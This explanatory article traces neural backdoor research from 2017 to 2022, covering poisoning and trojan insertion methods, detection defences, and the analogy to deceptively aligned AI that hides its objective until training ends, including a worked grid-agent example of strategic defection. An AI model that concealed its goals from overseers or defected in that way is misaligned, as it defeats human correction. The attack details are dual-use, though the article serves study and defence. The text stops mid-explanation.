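# Neural Backdoors as a Test Case for Hidden Objectives in AI, 2017 to 2022

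## What are a backdoored network and a hidden objective?

A neural backdoor, which some researchers call a trojan, is a behaviour hidden in a trained neural network that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. On all other inputs the network works as its user expects. Computer security researchers took up the subject in 2017, because many people use networks that somebody else has trained. By 2021 and 2022, some researchers in AI safety, the field that tries to prevent harm from advanced AI, were presenting backdoored networks as a small present-day model of a problem that worried them more, a future AI system with aims that its ordinary behaviour does not reveal.

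### Training and testing a classifier

The simplest backdoors are in image classifiers. A classifier gives an image one label from a fixed list. In a self-driving car, the list might be "stop sign", "speed-limit sign" and "warning sign". The network receives the image as a row of numbers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by stored values called weights and adds the results. The last layer outputs a probability for each label, and the network's answer is the label with the highest probability.

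Engineers do not normally choose the weights themselves. They collect a training set of images with correct labels, and a training algorithm adjusts the weights to shrink the loss, a measure of how far the network's answers lie from the correct ones. In symbols, the algorithm looks for

$$\Theta^* = \arg\min_{\Theta} \sum_{i} \mathcal{L}\left(F_{\Theta}(x_i), z_i\right)$$

where $F_{\Theta}(x_i)$ is the output of a network with weights $\Theta$ on training image $x_i$, $z_i$ is the correct label and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss. The sum runs over the training images and nothing else. What the network does with any other image is whatever happens to follow from the weights that fit these ones.

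For that reason engineers hold back some labelled images and check the finished network on them. Its accuracy is the share it labels correctly. A customer who buys a trained network can run the same check with private images. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which introduced the stop-sign example below, describes a customer who accepts the network only if its accuracy on the held-out images reaches some minimum.

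### The stop sign and the sticker

Suppose the firm that trains the sign classifier is dishonest. It copies some of the stop-sign images, pastes a small yellow square onto each copy, changes the label from "stop sign" to "speed-limit sign", and adds the copies to the training set. The training algorithm then finds weights that fit all the examples, including the altered ones. The trained network labels an ordinary stop sign correctly, but it labels a stop sign with a yellow sticker as a "speed-limit sign", and a car that relies on the network may drive straight through the junction.

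The yellow sticker is the trigger, and "speed-limit sign" is the target label, the output the attacker wants. Two percentages describe the result. Clean accuracy is the share of trigger-free images that the network labels correctly. Attack success rate is the share of triggered images that it labels as the attacker intended.

Gu and colleagues explain how one network can hold both behaviours by imagining three parts: an ordinary sign classifier, a separate network that only looks for the sticker, and a switch that overrides the classifier when the sticker appears. The attacker cannot deliver these as separate parts, because the customer usually specifies the network's layout, but can choose weights that make that layout do the work of all three. This requires no defect in the network, since such networks are designed to detect visual features and respond to them.

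The attacker's network must therefore meet two conditions. Its accuracy on the customer's held-out images must reach the customer's minimum, which is the only condition the customer checks. On images that carry the trigger, it must also give a label that the attacker chose and that differs from the one an honestly trained network would give.

A hypothetical example shows how that check can miss a backdoor. A customer has 10,000 test images, none with a yellow sticker, and requires at least 97% accuracy. The backdoored network labels 9,800 correctly, so its clean accuracy is 98% and the customer accepts it. But when it is given 1,000 stop signs with the sticker, it labels 970 of them as speed-limit signs, an attack success rate of 97%. The customer's results don't reveal this, and testing on a million sticker-free images would only measure the clean accuracy more precisely.

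The customer might miss the backdoor even if the test set happened to include the sticker that triggers it. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 images are stop signs with that sticker, and the network gets 97 of them wrong. It gets 9,702 of the other 9,900 right, for a total of 9,705 and an accuracy of 97.05%, which still passes. To find the backdoor, the customer would have to go through the individual errors and notice what the stop signs among them had in common.

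The customer would struggle to find the trigger by pasting stickers on signs and testing them. Just 20 colours, 50 shapes and 100 positions give 100,000 combinations, and the trigger doesn't have to be a sticker. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) catalogues attacks on machine learning, including backdoors in face-recognition systems that respond to sunglasses or earrings, and others that respond to a reflection in the picture.

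### Adversarial examples and ordinary poisoning

Two other attacks look much like backdoors.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a network gives the wrong answer. The network itself may not have been tampered with. NIST describes a case much like the running example, in which researchers put black and white stickers on road signs and a sign classifier misread them. Those researchers had to compute a pattern that exploited a weakness the classifier already had, whereas a backdoor attacker can choose any sticker, even an inconspicuous one, and train the network to respond to it. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, distinguish the two by timing, since attackers make adversarial examples at test time and insert backdoors at training time. A backdoor attacker must still act again later, to put the trigger in front of the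 camera. Gu and colleagues expected backdoors to remain a threat even if someone found a complete defence against adversarial examples.

Data poisoning means altering training examples so that the resulting model misbehaves. The dishonest firm above did this, but much poisoning is meant simply to make a model useless. NIST gives the example of spam messages padded with many words from legitimate email. A spam filter trained on them blocks so much legitimate email that it becomes useless. Such attacks usually show up in routine tests because they worsen the model's overall performance. A backdoor, by contrast, causes harm only on inputs that the customer's test set lacks.

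An attacker can create a backdoor without poisoning the training data. Someone with full control of training can change the algorithm's settings or, as Gu and colleagues point out, set the weights by hand. In that last case, searching the training data will not reveal the backdoor. Poisoning can also have effects other than a backdoor.

### AUROC, the usual score for a detector

If testing on clean images cannot expose a backdoor, the customer needs some other way to tell a backdoored network from a clean one. Researchers build detectors for this, programs that examine a whole network and return a number, higher for more suspicious. To compare detectors they mostly use a measure called AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The name comes from a graph. Pick a threshold, flag every network that scores above it, and record the share of backdoored networks flagged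 (the true positive rate, TPR) and the share of clean networks flagged by mistake (the false positive rate, FPR). Moving the threshold from high to low traces a curve, and

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \int_0^1 \mathrm{TPR}\; d\,\mathrm{FPR}.$$

The area equals the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen backdoored network higher than a randomly chosen clean one.

For example, a detector might give four backdoored networks scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and four clean ones scores of 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. There are 16 ways to pair a backdoored network with a clean one. The networks at 0.9 and 0.8 each outscore all four clean ones, the network at 0.6 outscores three, and the network at 0.3 outscores two. The detector therefore ranks 13 of the 16 pairs correctly, which is an AUROC of about 81%. Random guessing gives 50% and a perfect detector 100%. *ROC Curves and AUC*, an online statistics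 text, notes that a detector reliably below 50% is also informative, because one can reverse its verdicts.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't show where to set the threshold or reflect how rare backdoors are. A detector that flags 90% of backdoored networks and 10% of clean ones would usually have an AUROC of 90% or more. If it were run on 1,000 networks, only one of which had a backdoor, it would probably flag that one along with about 100 clean ones.

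### Hidden objectives

A hidden objective is an aim that a model itself pursues but that its ordinary behaviour does not reveal. The sign classifier turns images into labels and has no aims of its own. The aim in that case belongs to the firm that corrupted it.

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) explains hidden objectives through *King Lear*. Lear divides his kingdom according to how much his daughters say they love him, and two of them, who understand the test, tell him what he wants to hear, so their answers do not reveal their motives. Anthropic's researchers built a model that behaves similarly. They trained it to favour whatever it had learned that an automated grader scores highly, such as chocolate in recipes, whether or not it belongs there, and then trained it never to admit the reason. Researchers now routinely use models deliberately built this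 way. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, released 56 language models with implanted behaviours that the models do not admit to when asked.

The older worry was about objectives that nobody had implanted. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines researchers who test a promising AI in a sandbox, a sealed environment where it can do no harm. It performs excellently, and its performance improves as it becomes more intelligent. Smarter cars and robots also had fewer accidents, so the researchers release the AI, with disastrous results. Bostrom explains that "when dumb, smarter is safer; yet when smart, smarter is more dangerous". He calls this reversal the treacherous turn, in which an AI cooperates while it is weak, then strikes without warning once it is strong enough and begins to reshape the world according to its own values.

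Bostrom warns against reading this too narrowly as a plan to behave well, survive and attack later. An AI might accept its own shutdown, or even malfunction in some reassuring way, if that led its makers to trust a successor with similar goals. The AI may also not be pretending at the start. His example is an AI whose goal is to make its sponsor happy. For a long time it can do this only by being useful and pleasant, but once it is intelligent enough, it finds that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work more reliably. Its goal was the same all along, and even if it behaved honestly in early tests, they could not have shown where that goal would lead.

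*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) asks how machine learning might produce a system that behaves well for strategic reasons. It considers a trained model, called a mesa-optimizer, that itself searches for actions that score well by some internal standard. This internal standard is the mesa-objective, and the standard that the training process applies is the base objective. The two objectives can differ because training selects models by their behaviour. Suppose that pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and that training rewards light. A model whose objective is light and a model whose objective is button presses will behave identically, pressing the button as often as they can.

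In that case the match is an accident, whereas in deceptive alignment the model has a reason to produce it. The paper calls deceptive alignment hypothetical and defines it as a model acting as if it were optimizing the base objective because doing so protects a different mesa-objective from modification.

A toy example shows why an agent might hide its objective during training. An agent moves on a three-by-three grid for five rounds. Training rewards it for reaching corner A, but its own objective is to reach corner B in as many rounds as possible. The first two rounds are training, and if the agent doesn't go to A in either of them, the training process rewrites it to seek A from then on. Nothing changes the agent after round two. The agent knows all of this. If it heads for B straight away, it reaches B once and then goes to A for the other four rounds. If it goes to A twice and then switches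 to B, it reaches B three times. The agent therefore achieves more of its own objective by appearing well trained until training ends. Hubinger and colleagues call the switch defection, and in its most extreme form they identify it with Bostrom's treacherous turn.

The example assumes three conditions that the paper considers necessary for deceptive alignment. First, the model's objective must extend beyond the next update to its weights, since otherwise the update's effects would not matter to that objective. Second, the model must represent the fact that it is being selected for some base objective, and have some idea what that objective is. Third, it must expect the threat of modification to end, either because training stops or because of something it does itself. This expectation need not be correct, so a model could defect because it wrongly believed training was over. The paper treats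 whether these conditions are possible separately from whether they are likely.

The grid agent and the sign classifier both pass their tests, and both behave differently under a condition that the tester does not know to look for. For the classifier the condition is a yellow sticker, and for the agent it is the end of training. The Alignment Research Center, a research group, writes in *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* that the main difference between the two kinds of model is where they come from. An adversary makes a backdoored network, whereas a deceptively aligned one would come out of ordinary training. The person who chose the yellow sticker could tell the customer about it, but with deceptive alignment there may be nobody who chose the condition and could disclose it.

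## What did the first demonstrations show, and what threat did their authors name?

In the early demonstrations, a person always chose the hidden behaviour. In the first, the network served mainly to hide ordinary malware. Geigel (2013), an electrical engineer at the Polytechnic University of Puerto Rico, tampered with both the training data and the code around the network. Training then stored a malicious payload in the weights, alongside what the network needed for its normal task. When the network received one specific input, the program read the network's data as that payload. According to *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2018), the output could be a command such as "rm -rf /", which deletes the files on a Unix computer.

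Geigel's attack does its damage when the altered code runs the payload. The researchers who took up the subject in 2017 needed neither a payload nor altered code, because their attacks did harm by making the network give a wrong answer.

### Handwritten digits and traffic signs

Gu and colleagues started with MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. A network they trained on the clean images was 99.5% accurate. They tested two triggers, a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner and a small pattern of bright pixels in the same place. That corner is dark in all the clean images, so none of them could set off the backdoor by accident. They poisoned the training set as in the stop-sign example and retrained the network on it. In some runs they also had to change training settings such as the step size to get the training error to converge.

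The simpler attack made the network label one digit as another, such as a 7 as a 3, and was tested on all 90 possible pairs. Error on clean images was never more than 0.17 percentage points above that of a network without the backdoor. On triggered images, the network failed to give the attacker's label at most 0.09% of the time. The harder attack used one trigger to raise every digit's label by one, so that a 3 became a 4 and a 4 became a 5. It worked on more than 99% of triggered images, and the average clean error was 0.48%, slightly below the 0.50% of the network without the backdoor. A backdoor can therefore give a network a second way of labelling all its inputs, rather than just one wrong answer.

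The digit attack still worked when altered images made up 10% of the training set. A larger share made the trigger more reliable but caused more mistakes on clean images.

They used 8,612 American road images for the traffic-sign test, and a network that first finds the signs in a picture and then classifies them. They tried three triggers, each about the size of a Post-it note: a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower.

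| Network | Average clean accuracy | Clean accuracy on speed-limit signs | Triggered stop signs labelled as speed-limit signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 90.0% | 88.3% | not applicable |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

The averages understate the loss of accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs, which occurred in all three networks and reached 12 points in the bomb network. A customer who set a separate minimum for each kind of sign might well have rejected the bomb network, but one who looked only at the average would probably have accepted the other two.

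In another version, the trigger produced a random wrong label. That network correctly classified only 1.3% of images with the yellow square on the sign. The network without the backdoor correctly classified 82.0% of the same images, so the square alone does little to obscure a sign.

All of these triggers were digital edits. To test a physical one, Gu and colleagues stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The backdoored network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. The test used one photograph of one sign, so it shows that a physical trigger can work but not how reliably.

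They also looked inside the networks for the parts that detected the trigger. In the digit networks, some filters in the first layer responded specifically to the trigger. The traffic-sign networks had no such filters, but three groups of units in a later layer became active only when the trigger was in the picture.

### What happened when the user retrained the network

Many users save a great deal of computing time through transfer learning. They take a network that somebody else has trained, keep the layers that detect visual features, and retrain the last few for their own task. This retraining might also remove a backdoor, since the user's training data are clean.

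Gu and colleagues tested this with a scenario in which a user downloads the backdoored American network and adapts it to Swedish signs. The Swedish set has five categories and the American one has three, so the user retrains the final layers from scratch. The resulting network was 74.9% accurate on clean Swedish signs, compared with 72.7% for a network adapted from an American one without the backdoor. On signs with the trigger, their accuracies were 61.6% and 70.2%, respectively.

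The attacker could strengthen the effect by multiplying the weights that feed the three groups of trigger-detecting units. At a factor of 20, accuracy on triggered signs dropped to 45.1%. The 25% drop reported in the paper's abstract comes from this strengthened version. It was also less stealthy, because accuracy on clean signs fell to 68.3%.

Liu, Ma and colleagues found much the same in a network that estimates age from a photograph. After they retrained its last two layers to recognise gender, it was right on 76.2% of clean photographs and 56.0% of those with the trigger. A network without the backdoor, retrained the same way, was right on 74.8% of the photographs with the trigger.

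Only part of each attack survived the adaptation. The new task had new labels, so the attacker's target label was gone, and both teams counted the attack as a success if the trigger made the adapted network less accurate. In both tests, the user had also left most of the network unchanged. In the Swedish case, the unchanged part included the units that detect the trigger.

### Other ways to insert a backdoor

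In *Neural Trojans*, Liu, Xie and Srivastava (2017) imagined a system designer who buys a finished network from a dishonest vendor. They took the idea from hardware trojans, malicious changes to a computer chip that stay dormant except under rare conditions. Their trigger was an unexpected kind of input, the digit 4 printed in a computer font. The network was meant to read handwritten digits, but the vendor also trained it on 864 images of these printed 4s, all with a label of the vendor's choice.

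They built ten such networks, one for each possible target label. On new printed 4s, the backdoor worked 99.2% of the time on average. One of the target labels was 4, so in that network the attacker's answer was also the one a human reader would give. Accuracy on handwriting was 97.77%, compared with 97.97% for a network without a backdoor. When the buyer continued training the network on 12,000 clean images without holding the early layers fixed, printed 4s triggered this backdoor only 5.9% of the time.

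The vendor in that scenario controls the whole training process, but the attacker in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) has much less control. In the paper's example, a company trains its own face-recognition system to control who may enter its building, and someone on the team that collects the photographs adds a few false ones. This person hasn't seen the rest of the data and doesn't know what kind of network the company uses.

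They tested this on about 600,000 images of 1,283 people. In the smallest attack, the insider takes one photograph of a face, makes five copies with slight random noise, and labels them as an employee with more access. In all ten repetitions, the trained network identified that photograph and 20 new noisy copies of it as the employee. Accuracy on clean images stayed between 97.50% and 97.85%, compared with 97.83% without the poisoned images. The attack needs only five images out of about 600,000, but the backdoor is narrow, since it responds to near-copies of a single picture.

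A trigger that works for any face needs more images. The attack succeeded about 90% of the time with 57 training photographs in which the attacker had digitally added purple sunglasses to people's faces. Those 57 are less than 0.01% of the training set, but if the target had roughly 470 real images, the average for a person in the set, the false ones would make up about a tenth of the photographs under the target's name.

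The insider could also make the poison hard to see by blending the trigger into the photograph:

$$x' = \alpha k + (1-\alpha)x$$

where $x$ is the original photograph, $k$ is the trigger image and $\alpha$ sets how strongly the trigger shows. For glasses, the attacker applies the formula only to the pixels that the glasses cover. With $\alpha = 0.2$ in the training images the glasses are faint enough for a person to overlook, and the attacker can still wear them at full strength in front of the camera. This worked with 57 images for the larger sunglasses, but not for every trigger. With large black-framed glasses the same number gave a success rate of just 7.25%, and Chen and colleagues needed 577 images before all their patterns passed 90%.

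They then repeated the test with real glasses, which five friends wore while photographed from five angles. The poison now had to include real photographs as well as digital edits. With sunglasses, the attack succeeded 100% of the time for two of the five people after 40 poisoned images, but was still below 100% for the other three after 200. With reading glasses, 80 poisoned images guaranteed only a 20% success rate for each person. Getting a physical trigger to work for everybody was much harder than getting it to work once, as Gu and colleagues had done with the Post-it note.

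Liu, Ma and colleagues assumed an attacker who comes along after training has finished. The attacker downloads a published network, changes it and publishes it again, without ever having the original training data. The attacker first picks an area for the trigger, for example the outline of the Apple logo, and a unit in one of the network's middle layers that has strong connections to the layer before it. An optimisation then adjusts the pixels inside the outline until they strongly activate the unit. Each step is

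$$x \leftarrow x - \eta \, M \circ \frac{\partial}{\partial x}\bigl(v - f_n(x)\bigr)^2$$

where $f_n(x)$ is the output of unit $n$ on image $x$, $v$ is the high value that the attacker wants and $\eta$ is the step size. The mask $M$ is 1 inside the outline and 0 outside, so the rest of the image does not change. In one face-recognition network this took the chosen unit from 0 to 107.

The attacker doesn't have the original training data, so they use a similar search to produce substitute images. For each person the network was trained to recognize, the search produces an image that the network labels as that person with high confidence. These images rarely look like the people, but they work for retraining. The attacker then retrains the later layers on two versions of each image, one without the trigger and with its proper label, and one with the trigger and the target label.

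The attacker chooses the shape of the trigger, but the optimisation determines its pixels. Liu, Ma and colleagues had tried ordinary logos and found that they affected many units slightly but none strongly. Their trigger is partly like an adversarial example, because it exploits responses the network already has before retraining ties them to a new output.

They attacked five networks. For the face recogniser, clean accuracy fell by 2.6 points and the trigger worked on 95.5% of the original dataset's images. Clean accuracy fell by 3 points for a spoken-digit recogniser and 0.2 points for an age estimator, and the trigger worked on 100% of the original data for both. The fourth network classified sentences as positive or negative. Its trigger, a sequence of five words in a 64-word input, made the network classify the text as positive 90.8% of the time, and the attack reduced clean accuracy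 by 3.5 points. On a laptop, the sentence attack took under two hours and the face attack about three and a half days. The fifth network drove a simulated car.

### An untrustworthy supplier

All four teams warned that people rely on networks or data they cannot inspect. Gu and colleagues saw the danger in what they called the model supply chain, in which a user either pays a cloud company to train a network or downloads a finished one from a public collection. To show how much computing researchers were renting, they noted that the price of one type of Amazon machine hit its ceiling of $144 an hour two days before the 2017 deadline for a major machine-learning conference.

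Gu and colleagues also examined the Caffe Model Zoo, then the most popular public collection, which listed 39 networks. An attacker could edit its wiki to point to a backdoored network, break into the server that stored a file, or swap the file during an unencrypted download. Comparing the file's checksum, a short code computed from its contents, with the published one would reveal a swap. But 22 of the entries had no checksum. One popular network had a checksum that did not match its file, and none of the 24 comments under the entry mentioned the mismatch. Gu and colleagues suspected that the network's author had forgotten to update the checksum, but the mismatch suggests that real tampering could also have gone unnoticed. They recommended trusted sources and digital signatures, which are standard remedies in software security.

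The other teams placed the attacker at different points in the supply chain. Liu, Xie and Srivastava identified the vendor as the threat, Chen and colleagues an insider on the data team, and Liu, Ma and colleagues a stranger who republishes an altered network. Each attacker is a person with an ordinary motive, such as getting into a building.

Gu and colleagues do not discuss a model with goals of its own, a model that deceives the people who trained it, or long-term risk from advanced AI. Neither do Liu, Xie and Srivastava, who use "hidden functionality" to mean something the vendor put there. Liu, Ma and colleagues come closest when they remark that networks "carrying secret missions" are particularly dangerous, but the missions are the attacker's, and the sentence is about networks as commercial products that people will trade and install.

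The Register's *Creep learning* (2018) reported that another team, from universities in China and the United States, had found a way to insert trojans into trained networks. That team described the threat in grander terms, calling malicious networks "a significant threat to human society of the AI era". This claim is about how much damage tampering could do, and it doesn't depend on a network having goals of its own. The supply-chain account also persisted in *A Survey on Neural Trojans*, which looks back on the 2017 attacks and opens with users who put a network's integrity at risk by sending its training out to a cloud provider.

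### From wrong labels to wrong actions

In their fifth test, Liu, Ma and colleagues attacked a network that steers a simulated car by repeatedly taking in an image of the road and outputting a steering angle between −1 and 1. The trigger was a roadside billboard, and retraining taught the network to steer slightly to the right whenever the billboard was in view. The steering error was 0.018 without the billboard, the same as the original network's, but rose to 0.393 with it, and the car left the track. They pointed out that one wrong decision in such a system can lead to a series of them, because each turn of the wheel changes the next image the network receives.

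In *TrojDRL*, Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019) extended backdoors to reinforcement learning, and believed they were the first to do so. In reinforcement learning, an agent observes a situation, chooses an action and receives a numerical reward. Training adjusts the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, to raise the total reward. The researchers used six Atari video games, including Pong and Space Invaders. The trigger was a three-by-three-pixel patch in the top left corner of the screen.

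They wrote down the attacker's two aims in terms of expected reward. Let $\pi^*$ be an honestly trained policy, $\tilde{\pi}$ the backdoored one, $E$ the normal game and $\tilde{E}$ the same game with the trigger on screen. The attacker wants

$$|R(\pi^*, E) - R(\tilde{\pi}, E)| < \epsilon_1$$

for some small $\epsilon_1$, so that the backdoored agent plays normally, and also wants

$$R(\pi^*, E) - R(\tilde{\pi}, \tilde{E})$$

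to be as large as possible, so that it plays badly when the patch appears. An honest agent should play about equally well with or without the patch. Otherwise the patch could be spoiling the game in some ordinary way, by covering something the player needs to see.

To make the agent take a particular action when it sees the patch, the attacker has to tamper with rewards, giving the target action +1 and every other action −1. Rewarding the target action isn't enough, because the training method compares each action with the average action in the same situation. If every action earned a reward when the patch was visible, the agent would learn to expect a reward when it saw the patch but would have no reason to prefer one action over another. An attacker who controls the whole training process also forces the target action in half of the altered situations and some other action in the rest,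 so that the agent experiences both outcomes. In a second version, meant only to disrupt the agent's behavior, the attacker makes the agent act at random when the patch is visible and rewards it every time.

Kiourti and colleagues call this manipulation "reward hacking", but AI safety researchers normally use that phrase for a model that finds an unintended way to earn reward, with no attacker involved.

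The attack that made the agent take a chosen action could work with the patch in only 20,000 of 80 million training situations, or 0.025%. The resulting agents played as well as normal ones unless the patch was present, when they played poorly. Kiourti and colleagues considered two attackers, a dishonest company that does the training and someone who tampers with the environment in which a client trains. The second attacker cannot choose the agent's actions but can alter what it sees and what rewards it gets. They use "hidden behaviors" to mean behaviours that an attacker has added.

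The attacker can trigger these backdoors only by changing the picture the agent receives. *BACKDOORL* (Wang, Javed and colleagues, 2021) removed that requirement in two-player games, where the attacker can play against the victim and trigger the backdoor with a particular action. In four competitive environments, the victim's winning rate dropped by 17% to 37% when the backdoor was active. *PolicyCleanse* (2022) described this as the only effective backdoor attack then known against competitive agents, and mentioned possible variants in which the victim acts at random or stands still.

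A backdoored agent looks more like something with a hidden aim than a backdoored classifier does, a difference that safety researchers took up in 2021. The classifier outputs a single wrong label, such as "speed-limit sign", and whatever happens next depends on the car that receives it. Each of an agent's actions changes the situation in which it chooses the next, and someone watching would naturally describe the whole run by where it ends up, for instance off the road. The grid agent from the previous section, which goes to corner A during training and then heads for corner B, is an example. No single output would show its defection, which is a series of moves towards corner B.

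However, the likeness is weaker than it first appears. An agent with an aim should adapt when something gets in the way. If a wall stood between the grid agent and corner B, the agent would look for a way round. The Atari agent learned to take one fixed action, or random ones, while a patch was on the screen, and the simulated car learned to steer right, but neither was pursuing a goal. Kiourti and colleagues count the attack as a success when the agent scores badly at its original game, and Wang and colleagues when it wins less often, so an agent could do perfectly on either measure by acting incoherently. An attacker who sets the rewards could presumably train an agent to pursue a second goal whenever the trigger appears, which would be a much closer model of a hidden objective.

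## How can a backdoor be found when its trigger is unknown?

Someone who suspects a backdoor but doesn't know its trigger can't test for it directly. Researchers look for side effects, such as unusual patterns inside the network or a label that the network can be made to output with suspiciously small changes to its inputs. Which side effects they can look for depends on what they have access to. A company that trains its own network has the training data, the operator of a running system sees each input as it arrives, and someone who downloads a finished network may have only the weights and a few test images. Between 2018 and 2020, researchers published methods for all three situations, mostly for image classifiers.

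### Searching the training data

In the earlier example, an insider slips false photographs into a company's face-recognition training set. The company still has those photographs, but they are difficult to tell from the rest. Older defences against data poisoning look for training examples that make the network less accurate, and backdoor examples barely reduce its accuracy.

A backdoor leaves a trace inside the network. In the stop-sign example, the network recognises an ordinary speed-limit sign by its usual features, but labels an altered stop sign as a speed-limit sign because of the sticker. Although both images get the same label, the network's later layers respond to them differently.

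Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, measured this difference with tools from robust statistics, which deals with data that someone may have corrupted. They train a network on the suspect data and then take one label at a time. For each training image with that label, they record its representation, the list of numbers that one of the later layers outputs, and subtract the average representation for the label. They then find the direction in which the results are most spread out, which mathematicians call the top singular vector. An image's score is the square of its distance from the average in that direction:

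$$\tau_i = \bigl((R(x_i) - \hat{R}) \cdot v\bigr)^2$$

where $R(x_i)$ is the representation of image $x_i$, $\hat{R}$ is the average and $v$ is the top singular vector. They discard the images with the highest scores and train a new network on the rest.

Suppose a label has nine clean images and one poisoned image, each represented by two numbers. Four clean images are at (0, 1), four at (0, −1) and one at (0, 0), while the poisoned image is at (10, 0). The average is (1, 0). The first number varies much more than the second, so $v$ points along it. Each clean image is 1 away from the average in that direction and scores 1. The poisoned image is 9 away and scores 81.

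Tran and colleagues tested this method on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs with 5,000 training images for each of ten labels. They added 250 or 500 poisoned images to one label, using a single pixel or a small X or L as the trigger. In 20 of the 36 runs they list for their main type of network, the method removed every poisoned image. In the worst run, it missed 57 of 250. After retraining, triggered images received the attacker's label at most 1.5 percentage points more often than in a network trained without poisoned data. The same calculation failed on the raw pixels because photographs with the same label differ so much. Training amplifies the trigger because the trigger alone is enough to decide the label.

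They also proved when the method is sure to work. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the label's images is poisoned, and the representations of clean and poisoned images each have variance of at most $\sigma^2$ in any direction, it is enough that

$$\lVert \mu_D - \mu_W \rVert^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

where $\mu_D$ and $\mu_W$ are the average representations of the clean and the poisoned images. At 5% poison the averages must be about 11 times $\sigma$ apart, and at 1% about 24 times. The guarantee is therefore weakest against an attacker who needs very few examples. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), which applies the method to models of program code, reports attacks that succeed every time with 1% of the data poisoned.

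NeurIPS (2018), the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, published comments from four reviewers with it, and two of them were not convinced. They asked what would happen if a label naturally covered several kinds of thing, such as "mammals", and what an attacker who knew about the defence would do. The published paper partly answers the first question. With cats and dogs merged into a single label, "pets", the method still missed no more than six poisoned images in any run. The paper does not test an attacker who tries to evade the method.

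The procedure also does not test whether a backdoor is present. The user sets an upper limit on the share of poisoned images, and the method discards one and a half times that share of the images under every label, whether or not any are poisoned.

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, tried to determine whether training data had been poisoned. They record the activations (outputs) of the last hidden layer for every training example, compress each record to ten numbers, and split the examples of each label into two clusters. Because the algorithm produces two clusters even when all the data are clean, they need a further test. The most reliable one was to train a new network without one of the clusters and then have it classify the examples left out. If the cluster is clean, the new network mostly assigns the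 labels the examples already have, but if it consists of stickered stop signs labelled as speed-limit signs, the network mostly classifies them as stop signs.

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues scored each cluster by dividing the number of examples that kept their label by the number that went to the most common other label, and treated a score below 1 as a sign of poison. The score was at most 0.13 across ten poisoned labels and at least 3.5 for the same labels without poison. On handwritten digits with 10% of the data poisoned, their clustering sorted 99.97% of examples correctly, compared with 58.6% when they clustered the raw pixels instead. It made no mistakes on traffic signs and film reviews.

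Both methods need the poisoned examples to be in the data, so they can't help someone who downloads only a finished network. They also may not help if a network develops a trigger-like weakness in ordinary training, without an attacker. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) tests activation clustering on such weaknesses. Sets of images that contained the triggers scored no higher than sets that didn't, and some clean sets looked more suspicious than the triggered ones. A hidden objective that arose in ordinary training would presumably be just as hard to find this way, because there would be no mislabelled examples to separate from the rest.

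### Watching the inputs

An operator who cannot inspect the training data can still monitor the inputs the network receives. STRIP, a defence from 2019, relies on a backdoor trigger overriding everything else in the picture. The operator blends each incoming image with many unrelated clean images, one at a time, and records the label the network gives each blend. An ordinary stop sign gets a mixture of labels, but one with the trigger keeps getting the target label, as long as the trigger survives the blending.

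STRIP measures how mixed the answers are by their entropy,

$$H = -\sum_{k} p_k \log_2 p_k$$

where $p_k$ is the share of blends that receive label $k$. Suppose 100 blends of an ordinary sign come out as 40 stop signs, 35 speed-limit signs and 25 warning signs. The entropy is 1.56 bits. If 98 blends of a stickered sign come out as speed-limit signs and the other two as stop signs, it is only 0.14 bits, and the operator rejects the image.

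The operator does not need to know what the trigger looks like, but the check depends on the trigger working on almost any background. A sticker that affects only stop signs may lose its effect once a blend no longer looks like a stop sign. The check also cannot reveal a backdoor until somebody uses the trigger. That may be soon enough for a sticker on a road sign, since the operator can reject the picture before the car acts on it. But if an AI were to defect when it judged itself strong enough, its trigger would be its whole situation, which nobody can blend with something else, and the first warning might come too late.

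### Searching the finished model

*Neural Cleanse*, by Wang, Yao and colleagues, describes a way to check a downloaded network for a backdoor before using it. The method treats a backdoor as a shortcut. Making a clean sign classifier label every picture a speed-limit sign takes a large change to the pictures, but a small yellow square is enough for the backdoored one. For each label, the method therefore finds the smallest change that would make the network give that label to every picture, then checks whether one label needs an unusually small change. Researchers call this kind of search trigger inversion.

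A candidate trigger has two parts. The pattern $\Delta$ gives a colour for every pixel, and the mask $m$ gives every pixel a number from 0 to 1 that sets how far the pattern covers the original. Applied to an image $x$, they produce

$$x' = (1-m) \circ x + m \circ \Delta$$

For each label $y_t$, the defender takes a set $X$ of clean images and looks for the mask and pattern that solve

$$\min_{m,\,\Delta} \; \sum_{x \in X} \ell\bigl(y_t, f(x')\bigr) + \lambda \lvert m \rvert$$

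where $f$ is the network. The first term is the classification loss, measured against the suspected target label instead of the correct one, so it shrinks as more images receive that label. The second term is a penalty on the size of the mask, $\lvert m \rvert$, which is the sum of its values. Without it the search could simply paint a speed-limit sign over every picture. The weight $\lambda$ balances the two, and Wang, Yao and colleagues adjust it during the search so that the trigger works on more than 99% of the images.

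The search gives one mask size per label. To judge whether the smallest is abnormal, they use the median absolute deviation, or MAD. This is the median of the distances between the sizes and their own median. A label with mask size $s$ then has

$$\text{anomaly index} = \frac{\lvert s - \text{median} \rvert}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}}$$

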